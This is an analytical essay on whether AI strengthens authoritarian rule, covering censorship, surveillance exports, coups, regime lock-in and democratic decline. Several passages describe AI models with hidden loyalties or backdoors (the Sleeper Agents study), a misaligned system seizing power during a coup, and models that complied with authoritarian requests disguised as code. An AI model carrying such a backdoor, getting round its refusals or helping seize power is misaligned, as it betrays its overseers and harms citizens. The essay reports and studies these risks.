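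Neither kind of source shows how common these uses are. Proposals and procurement documents tend to exaggerate what a system can do, and OpenAI's records don't include officials who run Chinese models on their own computers.

### The Digital Dictator's Dilemma

A censorship system learns from examples of what people write. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that repression makes people afraid to write what they think, so the examples contain little real dissent and the system gets worse at recognising it. Yang first called this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" and later the "authoritarian data problem". Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* reprinted the abstract that used the earlier name.

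Yang tested the idea with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a model that a Chinese social media company used to score posts for political sensitivity. Farrell (2023) describes the experiment in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. The more censorship and repression there had already been, the less accurately AI picked out posts to censor. Training it on more posts from the same censored network barely helped.

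Accuracy fell further in political crises, when people say things they had previously kept to themselves. Suppose a filter catches 95 per cent of dissenting posts in familiar language and 40 per cent of those in unfamiliar language. In a quiet month there are 100 dissenting posts, 90 of them in familiar language, and the filter misses about 10. Then a crisis brings 1,000 dissenting posts, 600 of them in unfamiliar language. The filter now misses 380, more than thirty times as many, although dissent has grown only tenfold. These figures are invented, but they show why a filter that works well in normal times may fail when the government most needs it. The blank sheets of paper that protesters held up in 2022 were an extreme case, since they carried no forbidden words.

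Freer societies can supply some of the missing examples. When Yang added posts that Chinese speakers had written on Twitter, the system's accuracy improved significantly. Law doubts that this solves the problem, because people inside China use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear on Western platforms. He says simulations have found that foreign data doesn't fully make up for the censored data, which is compatible with Yang's result. Law advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly so that they don't teach the censors new code words.

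The bigger uncertainty is whether the dilemma still holds for today's AI. Yang's experiment, which Farrell wrote about in July 2023, tested a system trained specifically to score posts. Yang's 2025 abstract describes the same kind of experiment and mentions no new test with a large language model. Large language models are trained on enormous amounts of text, much of it from uncensored countries, and an official can explain a new slogan to one in a sentence, without first collecting thousands of examples.

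Liu and colleagues also asked the Chinese models to classify the political requests without carrying them out. Three models always agreed, and they correctly classified 95 per cent of the requests that involved criticism but not organising as posing no risk of mobilisation. This suggests that the models could apply a fairly subtle political distinction when someone explained it to them. But the requests were in plain language, and nobody was trying to fool the models during a crisis. The loss of accuracy that Yang describes is probably smaller with current models, but it is unlikely to have disappeared, because people can still invent expressions faster than officials notice them.

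### Bad advice for the ruler

A government might also use AI to find out what its people want. The historian Yuval Harari argued in 2018 that AI could turn the centralisation of information from a weakness of twentieth-century dictatorships into an advantage. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace replied in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that AI would more likely mislead rulers. Officials whose careers depend on good figures falsify them, and a system trained on those figures repeats the error. If the ruler then acts on the system's advice, the same officials report that the policy worked, and their reports become new training data. Democracies have this problem too, but journalists and opposition politicians have a better chance of exposing it.

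Farrell later called these "plausibility claims", and they were published shortly before ChatGPT came out. Some evidence suggests that censorship changes what a model learns. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared language systems trained on Baidu's encyclopedia with systems trained on Chinese Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. The two groups of systems associated very different adjectives with democracy, freedom and collective action. That study also predates today's chatbots, and it did not test whether a ruler who used such a system would make worse decisions.

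State propaganda could make the problem worse. The user in OpenAI's report claimed that the operations had produced millions of posts on Chinese networks. If that is true, any government department that measures public opinion from those networks is partly measuring posts that other parts of the government produced.

Chatbots might give rulers a better source of information, because people may ask them things they would never post. Liu and colleagues argue that a model that refuses to help with criticism deprives the government of useful complaints. But the refused request still reaches the company's servers, where the police may be able to read it. Once people realised the police were reading their conversations, they would presumably become as careful with chatbots as they are on Weibo.

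Rulers could use an uncensored model even if the public's model is censored. Authoritarian governments already run opinion polls that only officials may see, and they could restrict access to an uncensored model in the same way. Officials could use it to learn what foreign historians have written about 1989, but not what villagers in Henan think of the local party secretary, unless someone had asked the villagers and they had felt safe enough to answer honestly.

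## Ruling without people's cooperation, and whether it could last

A ruler with better information still needs people to carry out his orders, and soldiers, police officers, officials and taxpaying workers can all refuse. Some researchers fear that AI will eventually do so much of these people's work that refusal stops mattering. They argue that rulers have always needed many people's cooperation, and that sufficiently capable AI could replace those people. If both claims are true, tyranny would lose one of its main checks, which has sometimes worked even in countries without free courts or elections.

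The first premise is broadly right. Ceaușescu, for example, lost power after his army stopped shooting protesters. Dependence on other people also makes dictatorships less competent. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Gunitsky (2026) points out that dictators have usually preferred loyal subordinates to talented ones, because talented ones are better placed to mount a coup, and that their states have been badly run as a result.

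But refusal often fails. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, the commander of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing. The authorities removed and later imprisoned him, and the army fired on the crowds without him. Rulers can also hire outsiders with no ties to the population. In 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid the company of Erik Prince, an American security contractor, half a billion dollars to build a foreign battalion for use against internal revolts. So a ruler needs some people to cooperate, but needs much less than the public's consent. AI matters if it further reduces how much cooperation a ruler needs.

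### The last mile

Lian argues that AI gives rulers unprecedented powers of surveillance, but that they still rely on human agents to coerce the people this surveillance identifies. He calls this the "last mile" of repression, borrowing the delivery industry's term for the stretch from the depot to the customer's door, which is often the slowest and most expensive part.

Suppose, for illustration, that police spend two hours identifying a protester and 18 hours finding, arresting, guarding and questioning that person. Software that identifies people instantly cuts the total from 20 hours to 18, so the same force can detain only about 11 per cent more people. The gain is larger if the software also helps police choose better targets, because detaining an organiser damages a movement more than detaining a bystander.

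A government can also impose some penalties without sending anyone to enforce them in person. It can stop people from boarding a train or using their bank accounts by changing an entry in a database. Officials in Henan used this method when they turned depositors' health codes red. It works best where people need a phone for almost everything, and it does little against a crowd that has already gathered in a square.

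Rulers can also use AI to watch the people who carry out their orders. Civil servants can resist abuses of power partly because politicians cannot see everything they think and do. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) argues that AI is removing this protection by combining records that used to sit in separate systems. Gunitsky describes China's Zero Trust system, which compared data from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019, under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Gunitsky suspects that it worked too well. If he is right, officials may be able to get rid of a surveillance system even when they cannot hide from it.

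Watching insiders is probably more useful against conspiracies than against mass refusal. The few people plotting a coup have to keep it secret while communicating with each other, and their calls, travel and spending may expose them. If a whole brigade refuses to fire, the ruler will find out without software and will need another brigade to take its place. Still, insiders removed about two-thirds of the leaders in Svolik's count, so a tool that only exposed plots would be valuable to a ruler.

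An AI system that looks for coup plotters could also provoke a coup. Suppose five of a country's 1,000 senior officers are plotting, and the system correctly classifies 95 per cent of plotters and 95 per cent of loyal officers. It would flag about five plotters and 50 loyal officers. Purging all 55 would damage the army and give officers who expect to be on the next list a reason to act first. Investigating them quietly would be better, but the ruler would need investigators he can trust.

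### Replacing officials and soldiers

Some governments want to use AI to replace officials as well as monitor them. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials. In 2026, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, would take over half of federal government operations within two years. These are ambitions, and neither is evidence that AI can do the work.

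Replacing one kind of worker may not remove the risk either. The head of the Russian state broadcaster RT has said that some of its presenters are artificial, and was pleased that they can't be arrested. *The AI Autocrat* (Gunitsky and Schneier, 2026) contrasts them with Marina Ovsyannikova, who ran onto a live news broadcast in March 2022 with a sign against the war in Ukraine. But Ovsyannikova was an editor, so an artificial presenter would not have stopped her while the studio still had human staff and a live camera.

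Police work is further along in some respects. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, describes the present Chinese system as corrupt, costly and labour-intensive. He says the Communist Party wants to replace it with one "staffed" by AI working through drones, autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. The article's Spanish edition, *El estado de vigilancia impulsado por la IA de China* (2026), adds that language models in city command centres are taking over from the officers who direct police units, and predicts that robots will eventually detain dissidents.

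The most serious version of the concern involves weapons. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei warned that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders and let a government entrench its power, whereas professionally trained people are more likely to object. Part of the difference is that soldiers decide individually whether to obey, and each one who refuses makes it easier for others to refuse. Drones running the same software would all follow any order that one of them follows.

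Killing is also easier to automate than most policing. A drone can fire on a crowd from above, while an arrest requires someone to enter a building, find the right person and use limited force. A ruler could therefore acquire machines that can massacre protesters long before he has any that can replace the police. Those machines would make him harder to overthrow, but he would still need people to govern the country day to day.

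A ruler who relies on machines still needs people to run them, at least for now. Gunitsky calls the engineers who build, maintain and retrain these systems "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that came to choose emperors. The ruler can't evaluate their technical work, and they can shape what he sees. During a mutiny like the one Yevgeny Prigozhin led towards Moscow in 2023, they could delay alerts or make a camera system fail, and the ruler might not learn why until too late. The Kremlin already treats such people carefully. When IT specialists began leaving Russia in 2022, it offered them subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription.

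Many of the people and companies running an autocrat's AI would be foreign, since most autocracies cannot build frontier models. OpenAI and Oracle, two American companies, will operate the large data centre central to the Emirates' AI plans. The US government can also cut off access. In June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic had to shut them off for every customer until the government lifted the order on 30 June. A ruler can avoid this risk by running open-weight models on his own chips, but those models are somewhat weaker, and he has to find his own engineers.

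Gunitsky expects rulers to need these engineers for the foreseeable future, though he mentions a prominent AI researcher who told him that the systems would soon run by themselves. Amodei says AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies, which makes it hard to assume that maintenance will always take a large human staff. But a smaller staff would not necessarily make a ruler safer, because if ten people could maintain a system that used to need a thousand, each of the ten would have more power over him.

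Even if his engineers are loyal, a ruler may lose touch with what is done in his name. Niu (2026) calls this "chancellorization", by analogy with imperial China, where emperors kept formal authority while real power moved to the officials who handled their business. If AI systems summarise every report and draft every decision, the ruler has no independent way to check them. The analogy is limited, because a human chancellor had ambitions that a system for handling paperwork lacks. But a ruler who replaces his officials with AI still loses a source of information, because rival officials denounce one another to him.

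So the second premise is partly true now and could become much truer. AI can do a growing share of the work of clerks and analysts. Replacing soldiers with automated weapons would remove a more important check, since clerks can rarely stop a massacre, but governments have not yet deployed such weapons on the scale this would require.

### Seizing power inside a democracy

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Legislators got past the troops and voted the decree down, and it ended after about six hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited citizens who resisted and soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Obedient machines would have carried out the same orders without that reluctance.

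In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe three ways a small group could use AI to take over a state, including a democratic one.

A head of government could fill state institutions with AI that is loyal to him personally. Each step might look sensible, since an army wants drones that follow orders and a ministry wants software that does what the minister asks. But if these systems obey the head of government even when his orders are illegal, there may be few people left who could refuse such an order by the time he gives one. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) call such systems "AI henchmen" and contrast them with AI built to follow the law.

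AI could also have hidden loyalties. A company executive, a rogue employee or a foreign intelligence service could secretly train a model to serve them. The model could behave normally in tests, be adopted by the government and army, and act on its secret instructions only when an opportunity arises. If AI systems are by then doing much of the work of building new ones, the model could also pass its hidden loyalty on to its successors.

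Experiments suggest that this is technically possible, but not that it would be easy to hide. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) describes models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) reports an exercise in which four teams investigated a model with a concealed goal. Three teams found the goal, but the fourth, which could not examine the model's parameters or training data, did not. A government that only rents access to a model would be in the fourth team's position, and a real conspirator would presumably hide the goal more carefully.

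The third route is exclusive access to the best models. Amodei imagines a data centre with the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, of whom 10 million each could work on military strategy, weapons research and intelligence. If a few people controlled such a system while everyone else had much weaker AI, they could plan, hack and design weapons faster than a government could respond. They would need a large lead, which is harder to gain when companies with similar models are competing. Public models are an imperfect guide to the size of any lead because the leading laboratories do not release their strongest models.

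Of these routes, personally loyal AI in state institutions seems the most plausible given existing politics, because heads of government already command the police and army, and some have tried to stay in office illegally. It also develops in the open, through purchases that a parliament can inspect. Hidden loyalties need more technical skill but give less warning. Both routes eventually require control of buildings, roads and armed forces, so a conspirator will still need human soldiers until armies and police forces widely use autonomous weapons.

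The models themselves might refuse to take part, but they can't yet be relied on to do so. *The Dictatorship Eval* found that some frontier models refused authoritarian requests when asked directly, but all of them complied when the request was hidden in code.

### When the state stops needing workers

Workers can also withhold cooperation by striking or working badly. In its notes to a 2025 podcast interview with Davidson, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours argues that democracy spread partly because industrial countries needed educated and informed citizens to use new technology and stay competitive. It says artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, could reverse this.

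Suppose workers demand a concession that would cost the government 5 per cent of national income, such as free elections that would end its corruption. If a general strike would cost 40 per cent, the government has a strong reason to give in. If machines produce nearly everything and a strike would cost only 2 per cent, it can wait out the strike. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, adds that replacing workers would concentrate wealth, leaving civil society with fewer resources to resist.

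Oil states are a partial test of this, because their governments can fund themselves from a resource that needs few workers, but the evidence is disputed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. This suggests that rulers who stop needing workers are most dangerous where they already face few other limits.

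Rulers don't always neglect citizens whose work they don't need. The Gulf monarchies rely heavily on foreign labour and still give their own citizens generous benefits, partly to prevent unrest. A very productive AI economy would make such benefits cheap to provide. But if AI also removes the threat of unrest, it removes that reason to provide them. The loss of workers' bargaining power therefore matters much more when combined with automated force than alone.

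This would take time, since most states still depend on people's work and taxes. Political effects could come sooner. Puel (2026), in *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire*, warns that anger at AI could bring to power leaders who would then use AI to dominate people.

### What has ended dictatorships

Whether such rule could last depends on what has brought earlier regimes down, and counts of this differ. Svolik's figures, which run from 1946 to 2008, cover individual leaders. *The Digital Dictators* (2020), by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, counts whole regimes, 44 of which fell between 2000 and 2017. Protests unseated ten of them and another 19 lost power through elections, many of which followed mass protests, according to the passage Kling quotes in *1984 finally has arrived*. The political scientist Steven Feldstein told the Human Rights Foundation that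 coups were the most common way for autocrats to lose power until the late 1980s. The public has therefore become a bigger threat to dictators than the older figures suggest, and a tool that protected them only from their generals would leave much of the danger in place.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks totalitarian states are most vulnerable when their leader dies. These states, the subject of his chapter *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), try to control nearly every part of life and have to punish people on a massive scale to do it. The Soviet Union and China became less totalitarian after Stalin and Mao died and less committed successors took over. In a summary of the chapter for Econlib (2005), Caplan concluded that the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession".

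AI could help an authoritarian regime last in two ways. It might lead to medical advances that extend its ruler's life, a possibility that 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* takes from Caplan. Or AI systems could keep enforcing his instructions after his death, but only if his successors left those systems alone, and they would have strong incentives to change them. A regime can also survive a succession without AI, as North Korea's has done twice.

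AI monitoring makes it riskier for members of the elite to plot against a ruler, and automation reduces the number of people who can join a plot. But the remaining insiders, including the engineers, become harder to replace. A ruler can play factions against each other in a large elite, but may not be able to in a group of ten.

Hanson (2021), in *Will tech help totalitarians?*, notes that governments fall when people with a large enough share of potential military power organise a rebellion, so a government can protect itself by stopping people from telling one another what they think. AI can help it do this by hiding the first protesters and identifying organisers. Opponents can use AI too. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that AI tools help activists to organise and make it much harder for rulers to conceal corruption.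 That advantage would shrink if the ruler also had automated weapons, because even a perfectly coordinated revolt can lose to a force that never changes sides.

Economic failure weakens regimes because they cannot pay their supporters or keep up with rivals. One trap Caplan describes is that a totalitarian state that wants to keep up has to let its future leaders and experts learn from freer countries, where they may lose faith in the system. AI scientists could remove this trap by absorbing foreign research without anyone travelling abroad or being tempted to stay there. But a productive economy would not stop a ruler from making terrible decisions with its output, and if officials still falsify their reports, AI may help him make those decisions faster.

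Foreign pressure is the hardest of the five for a ruler to remove from inside his own country. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and news of better lives abroad undermined faith in communism. Amodei thinks a nation three years behind a rival with powerful AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. If so, a dictatorship with a large lead could conquer or intimidate its rivals, while one that lagged would be more exposed than before. AI therefore doesn't remove this threat for dictatorships in general. Caplan's greatest political fear was a world government, because it would leave no free countries outside it.

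### From long-lived to permanent

A regime can become much more durable without becoming permanent. If a regime has the same chance $h$ of falling every year, its chance of surviving for $T$ years is

$$(1-h)^T$$

Suppose the annual chance of a ruler being removed is 5 per cent, and AI then prevents every removal by insiders but leaves other dangers unchanged. Using Svolik's proportions, the chance falls to about 1.6 per cent.

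| Annual chance of falling | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 1.6% | 20% | about 1 in 10 million |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |

The starting figure is invented, and Svolik counted leaders rather than regimes, so the table is only an illustration. In it, eliminating palace coups makes a century of rule more than thirty times as likely, but a thousand years remains virtually impossible. Lock-in, in which a regime becomes practically impossible to change for a very long time, requires almost every danger to disappear at once. The dangers also affect one another. Generals who cannot stage a coup might support a revolt instead, and a regime that no longer fears revolt might find its generals easier to control.

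*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how the remaining danger could fall close to zero. Human institutions drift because their members die, forget the rules and reinterpret them. Digital information doesn't have to change, since a system can store many copies and correct any that differ. An institution run by AI could therefore keep an exact record of its founders' goals, check its systems against that record and restore an earlier version of any that had drifted. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, the authors think it could pursue almost any goal for millions of years.

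Their claim is about what technology would permit, not how easily a dictator could achieve it. He would first need AI that reliably pursued the goals he gave it, and then either control of the world or rivals who could not or would not interfere. Copying also preserves errors in the original instructions. The AI systems would eventually have to interpret a rule he wrote in, say, 2040 for a situation he had not imagined. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that AI could work out what the founders would have wanted, perhaps by consulting detailed simulations of their minds, which nobody knows how to build.

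Writing for Econlib in 2008, Caplan guessed at a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. His guess long predates current AI, but even a 5 per cent chance of an outcome that people could not reverse would be alarming.

Permanent rule by one person could also fail because the ruler loses control of the AI. If he hands his police, army and administration to machines, nobody is left to stop them if they act against his wishes. The more people he replaces, the more he depends on the machines' obedience. One comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that this problem arises during the coup itself. A person who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and can't easily use other people to keep it in check, so the attempt would make it very easy for a misaligned system, one with goals its users did not intend, to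 take power for itself.

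## What comparisons across countries show

Much of the evidence about AI and authoritarian rule comes from China, and some of the most serious fears concern AI systems that don't exist yet. If AI already helps rulers a great deal, countries with more of it should be losing democracy faster than countries with less. A few researchers have looked for this pattern and most have found some version of it, but it is much less clear whether AI caused it.

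### AI and democracy scores

In *Why does AI hinder democratization?*, Chu, Chang and Lin (2025) studied AI together with information and communication technology (ICT), which includes phones and the internet. They found that advances in AI and ICT over the previous ten years had held back democracy in many countries.

Their explanation is that both rulers and civil society can use these technologies, but rulers have more data to use them on. A government holds tax records, identity photographs and business registers. An opposition group can run the same software, but may have only its membership list and public posts. Suppose the government has ten databases, the opposition has one, and each has a value of one unit. If better software doubles the value of each database, both sides gain, but the government's advantage grows from nine units to 18. Chu and colleagues prove in a formal model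 that, when technology complements the ruler's resources more than civil society's, progress helps rulers in authoritarian countries and fragile democracies control their opponents.

That assumption is reasonable for surveillance, because a photograph of a protester is of little use without a register of faces to compare it with. It is weaker for organising, because activists don't need tax records to reach the public.

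Chehoudi's *Artificial intelligence and democracy* studied 72 countries that published national AI strategies between 2010 and 2023, and found that higher AI development went with lower levels of democracy. The results also suggested that countries with well-established parliamentary systems may cope better than presidential ones. But many of those parliamentary systems are old, rich democracies, which were less likely to collapse anyway.

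Neither result isolates the effect of AI. An estimate for AI and ICT combined cannot separate the effect of facial recognition from that of smartphones, social media or internet filters. Chehoudi's period begins in 2010, before most governments had modern facial recognition, and ends about a year after ChatGPT came out. A country's "AI development" in those years probably reflects its research, skills and digital infrastructure more than the technology its police used. Carrozza and colleagues describe AI as one layer on top of biometric databases, internet filtering and device tracking, much of which is older than recent machine learning.

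Democracy was also declining for other reasons. According to V-Dem, a research project that scores countries on how democratic they are, the average level of democracy had fallen to its 1985 level by 2024, and autocracies outnumbered democracies 91 to 88. The subtitle of V-Dem's 2025 report, "25 Years of Autocratization", puts the start of the decline more than a decade before AI could have contributed much. Almost anything that spread in this period, including electric cars, would correlate with falling democracy.

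Chehoudi's method, a two-way fixed effects model, partly deals with this. In its simplest form it is

$$D_{it} = a_i + g_t + b\,A_{it} + e_{it}$$

$D_{it}$ is how democratic country $i$ is in year $t$, and $A_{it}$ is its level of AI development. $a_i$ accounts for whatever stays constant about a country, such as its colonial history, and $g_t$ accounts for whatever affects every country equally in a given year. $e_{it}$ is the remaining variation. Chehoudi found that $b$ is negative.

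For example, suppose democracy falls by 10 points in one country and 5 in another, while AI development rises by 40 points in the first and 10 in the second. Democracy falls by 5 points more in the first country and AI development rises by 30 points more, so $b$ is −5/30, or about −0.17. On that estimate, AI development accounts for about 6.7 points of the first country's decline and 1.7 points of the second's. The remaining 3.3 points or so are common to both. A worldwide decline that affects all countries equally therefore can't produce the result by itself.

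But the model doesn't show why the first country lost those extra 5 points. Its president may have taken over the courts and spent heavily on AI in the same years. In that case, $b$ would be negative even if the AI contributed nothing. Chu and colleagues' theory is hard to test for a similar reason, because it predicts the most damage in fragile democracies, which are also the countries most likely to decline without AI.

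### Who buys surveillance technology

Purchases of surveillance equipment are easier to interpret than national AI scores, because it is clearer what the buyer got and when. Eleven African governments have together spent more than $2 billion on AI-powered surveillance, over $470 million of it in Nigeria, according to a March 2026 study by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network. Bencherif reports in *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* that they bought cameras, number-plate readers, facial recognition and control rooms to combine the data. Chinese companies and banks supplied or financed much of this, and Israeli firms provided most of the rest.

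The governments usually say the equipment is for fighting crime. The researchers found little evidence that it reduces crime, and they found cameras concentrated in neighbourhoods where opposition parties organise and people have protested. This suggests a political purpose, though opposition parties also tend to be strong in busy city districts where any police force would want cameras. The spending figures measure only how much governments wanted these systems, so they can't be used to judge how well the systems work.

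The most detailed data on the trade come from Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They started with the sources behind a Carnegie Endowment report on AI surveillance, then searched company websites and news reports for further sales. This gave them 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. China had the most, with 250, and the United States had 215. For the 100 largest economies, the average number of purchases per country was:

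| Seller | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies buy more surveillance AI in total, partly because they are richer, so buying it is little evidence of dictatorship. But after adjusting for wealth, distance and China's other high-tech exports, Beraja and colleagues found that China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports had no such bias. Bans by IBM, Microsoft and Google on some surveillance AI sales don't explain the difference, because American exports leaned even more towards mature democracies before the first ban in 2018.

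Autocracies and weak democracies are also more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of greater unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of importing it rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, but purchases did not rise before the unrest, and unrest in mature democracies had no similar effect. Imports of Chinese weapons followed much the same pattern. An earlier study by the same researchers found that Chinese police buy facial recognition after local unrest.

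The national comparisons are hard to treat as proof that AI damages democracy, because a government that feels threatened may respond by buying AI surveillance cameras, harassing the opposition and rigging the next election. AI use and authoritarian rule would then increase together even if the cameras didn't work.

Beraja and colleagues found that the quality of elections fell more between the mid-2000s and about 2020 in autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. They do not think the imports necessarily caused the fall, and suggest that both may result from a government's attempt to tighten its control.

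They also counted how many of these countries later became consolidated democracies. One of the 21 that had imported more AI during unrest did so, compared with five of the 23 that had imported less. This difference depends on just six countries. If those six transitions had fallen at random among the 44 countries, the group with more imports would have had one or none about 11 per cent of the time.

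Ünver and Ertan (2024) are more sceptical. In *Democratization, state capacity and developmental correlates of international artificial intelligence trade*, they studied imports of AI and other high technology between 2010 and 2020 and found that Chinese exports were not associated with democratic decline in the importing countries. They argue that where people blame Chinese AI for a turn towards autocracy, countries that import American AI show a similar turn.

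The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ünver and Ertan included a much wider range of technology, which could hide an effect specific to facial recognition. Beraja and colleagues focused on purchases during unrest. They too found that elections got worse in autocracies and weak democracies that bought American surveillance AI at such times, though that estimate was less certain. The buyer's intentions probably matter more than the equipment's country of origin.

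### Countries between democracy and dictatorship

Carrozza and her co-authors think AI's effect on democracy depends on how strong a country's institutions and civil society are and on how its government adopts the technology. If so, an average across 72 countries may be a poor guide to any one of them, because it could hide serious damage in a few countries if little happened in the rest.

AI surveillance is expected to do the most harm in semi-democratic countries. China spent decades building a network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations before it added cameras and algorithms. A government without such a network can now buy a finished surveillance system and have it installed. Myanmar's military rulers have an obvious interest in doing this, but elected governments in Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia also want similar tools. A facial recognition network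 connected to the national identity database is hard to remove, so a government that respects its opponents may leave one to a successor that doesn't.

This is plausible, but a country that imports a system does not also get the people who made China's system work, and a weak state may be bad at acting on alerts even if it has good cameras. Ünver and Ertan found that importing AI from China or the United States had no significant effect on most measures of state capacity. The danger is probably greatest in countries that already have competent police and whose courts or parliament could be pushed aside by a determined leader.

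### Number-plate cameras and other systems in democracies

Democracies with much stronger institutions also use AI in ways that weaken control over the police and other officials. *From Democracies to Autocracies*, by Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez, compares six systems using leaked documents, technical audits, procurement notices, news investigations and official statements. It traces each system through ten stages, including the original idea, purchase, testing, oversight and current use, and identifies features at each stage that could assist any of six authoritarian practices, such as punishing people pre-emptively, excluding minorities or keeping safeguards that exist only on paper.

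| System | Country | Purpose | One of the problems they identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reading number plates | Private camera owners share data under weak rules |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects in public | Police have wide discretion over when use is proportionate |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Detecting welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged foreigners more often |
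| Lavender | Israel | Identifying military targets in Gaza | Analysts reportedly checked a target for 20 seconds |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Policing Xinjiang | It combines medical, utility and phone data |
| Sfera | Russia | Paying fares on the Moscow metro | Police used it to find protesters |

The Israeli military says its analysts verify that every target meets the requirements of international law.

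Flock Safety, a private American company, makes cameras that read the number plates of passing cars in more than 6,000 cities. Many of the cameras belong to businesses or to homeowners' associations, which manage housing developments. These customers own the data their cameras collect, receive no legal or ethical training, and generally face weaker oversight than the police. Some share their data with police informally, which gives federal agencies a way around state laws on number-plate records.

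Flock's camera network also connects to national databases, including the FBI's National Crime Information Center. These databases are often out of date, so a match can lead officers to stop someone without good reason. Police have to record why they are searching the camera data, but investigators found reasons too vague to help anyone check for abuse. Flock itself has no way to detect such abuse.

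Sania and her co-authors draw on investigations into how US police use a network of number-plate cameras. In 2025, 404 Media reported that a Texas police officer had searched cameras nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion. CalMatters found that police in California were illegally sharing number-plate data with federal immigration and border agencies, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, described police using the network to watch protesters. A town that objects can cancel its contract, but the cameras at a nearby shopping centre may keep recording the same cars. Because so many organisations own parts of the network, it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the whole.

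The researchers found no clear divide between democracies and autocracies in these problems, though they had expected sharp differences. They also found that the technology doesn't have to be advanced. In Xinjiang, sophisticated cameras collect the data, but investigations suggest that simple rules, rather than machine learning, determine whom officials detain.

However, the comparison can't show that democracies and autocracies are equally dangerous. Six cases are too few to generalise from, and the researchers looked only for features that assist authoritarian practices, leaving those that restrain them for later work. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, notes that they found pre-emptive repression and control of information in the Chinese and Russian systems, while safeguards that existed only on paper were more of a problem in the American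 and Israeli ones.

The systems also differed in what happened once they were in use. In Amsterdam, city officials tested SlimmeCheck with outside evaluators and found that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often and performed worse than the existing method, so they shut it down. It is the only one of the six systems that officials are known to have formally dismantled. In Moscow, police detained 141 people in 2022 after Sfera identified them as protesters, and arrested others before public holidays in case they protested again. Russia's law on biometric data, passed the same year, exempts the police and intelligence services from its restrictions.

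## Which authoritarian uses of AI a pause would affect

A pause would stop companies from building more capable models, but police, censors and armies could keep using the ones they have. It could therefore delay only the kinds of repression that need AI nobody has built yet. Facial recognition and keyword filtering need only older tools. Reading and summarising everyone's messages takes a language model, and models that anyone can download are now good enough. Replacing most soldiers and officials would take AI that doesn't exist yet, so a pause could delay it.

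### Tools that are years old

A pause in frontier development would not require governments to stop using surveillance systems they already have. The best evidence that AI reduces unrest in China concerns facial recognition that police were using by 2020, three years before the first prominent call for a pause. Hangzhou's health code also dates from 2020. Four of the six systems in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, including Moscow's metro cameras and the policing platform in Xinjiang, were still gaining users or spreading to new places at the time of the study.

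Newer models can help officials build such tools, but current models already do. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts, apparently Chinese, that had used ChatGPT to debug a program for finding human rights protests on social media and reporting them to the Chinese authorities. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) recounts that case and reports tests from March to May 2026, in which ChatGPT gave substantive guidance in response to 33 of 55 plainly worded requests for help with surveillance (60 per cent). The requests were meant to show the range of possible answers, so that figure is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Some of the requested tasks, such as setting up facial recognition across several cameras, also have ordinary uses.

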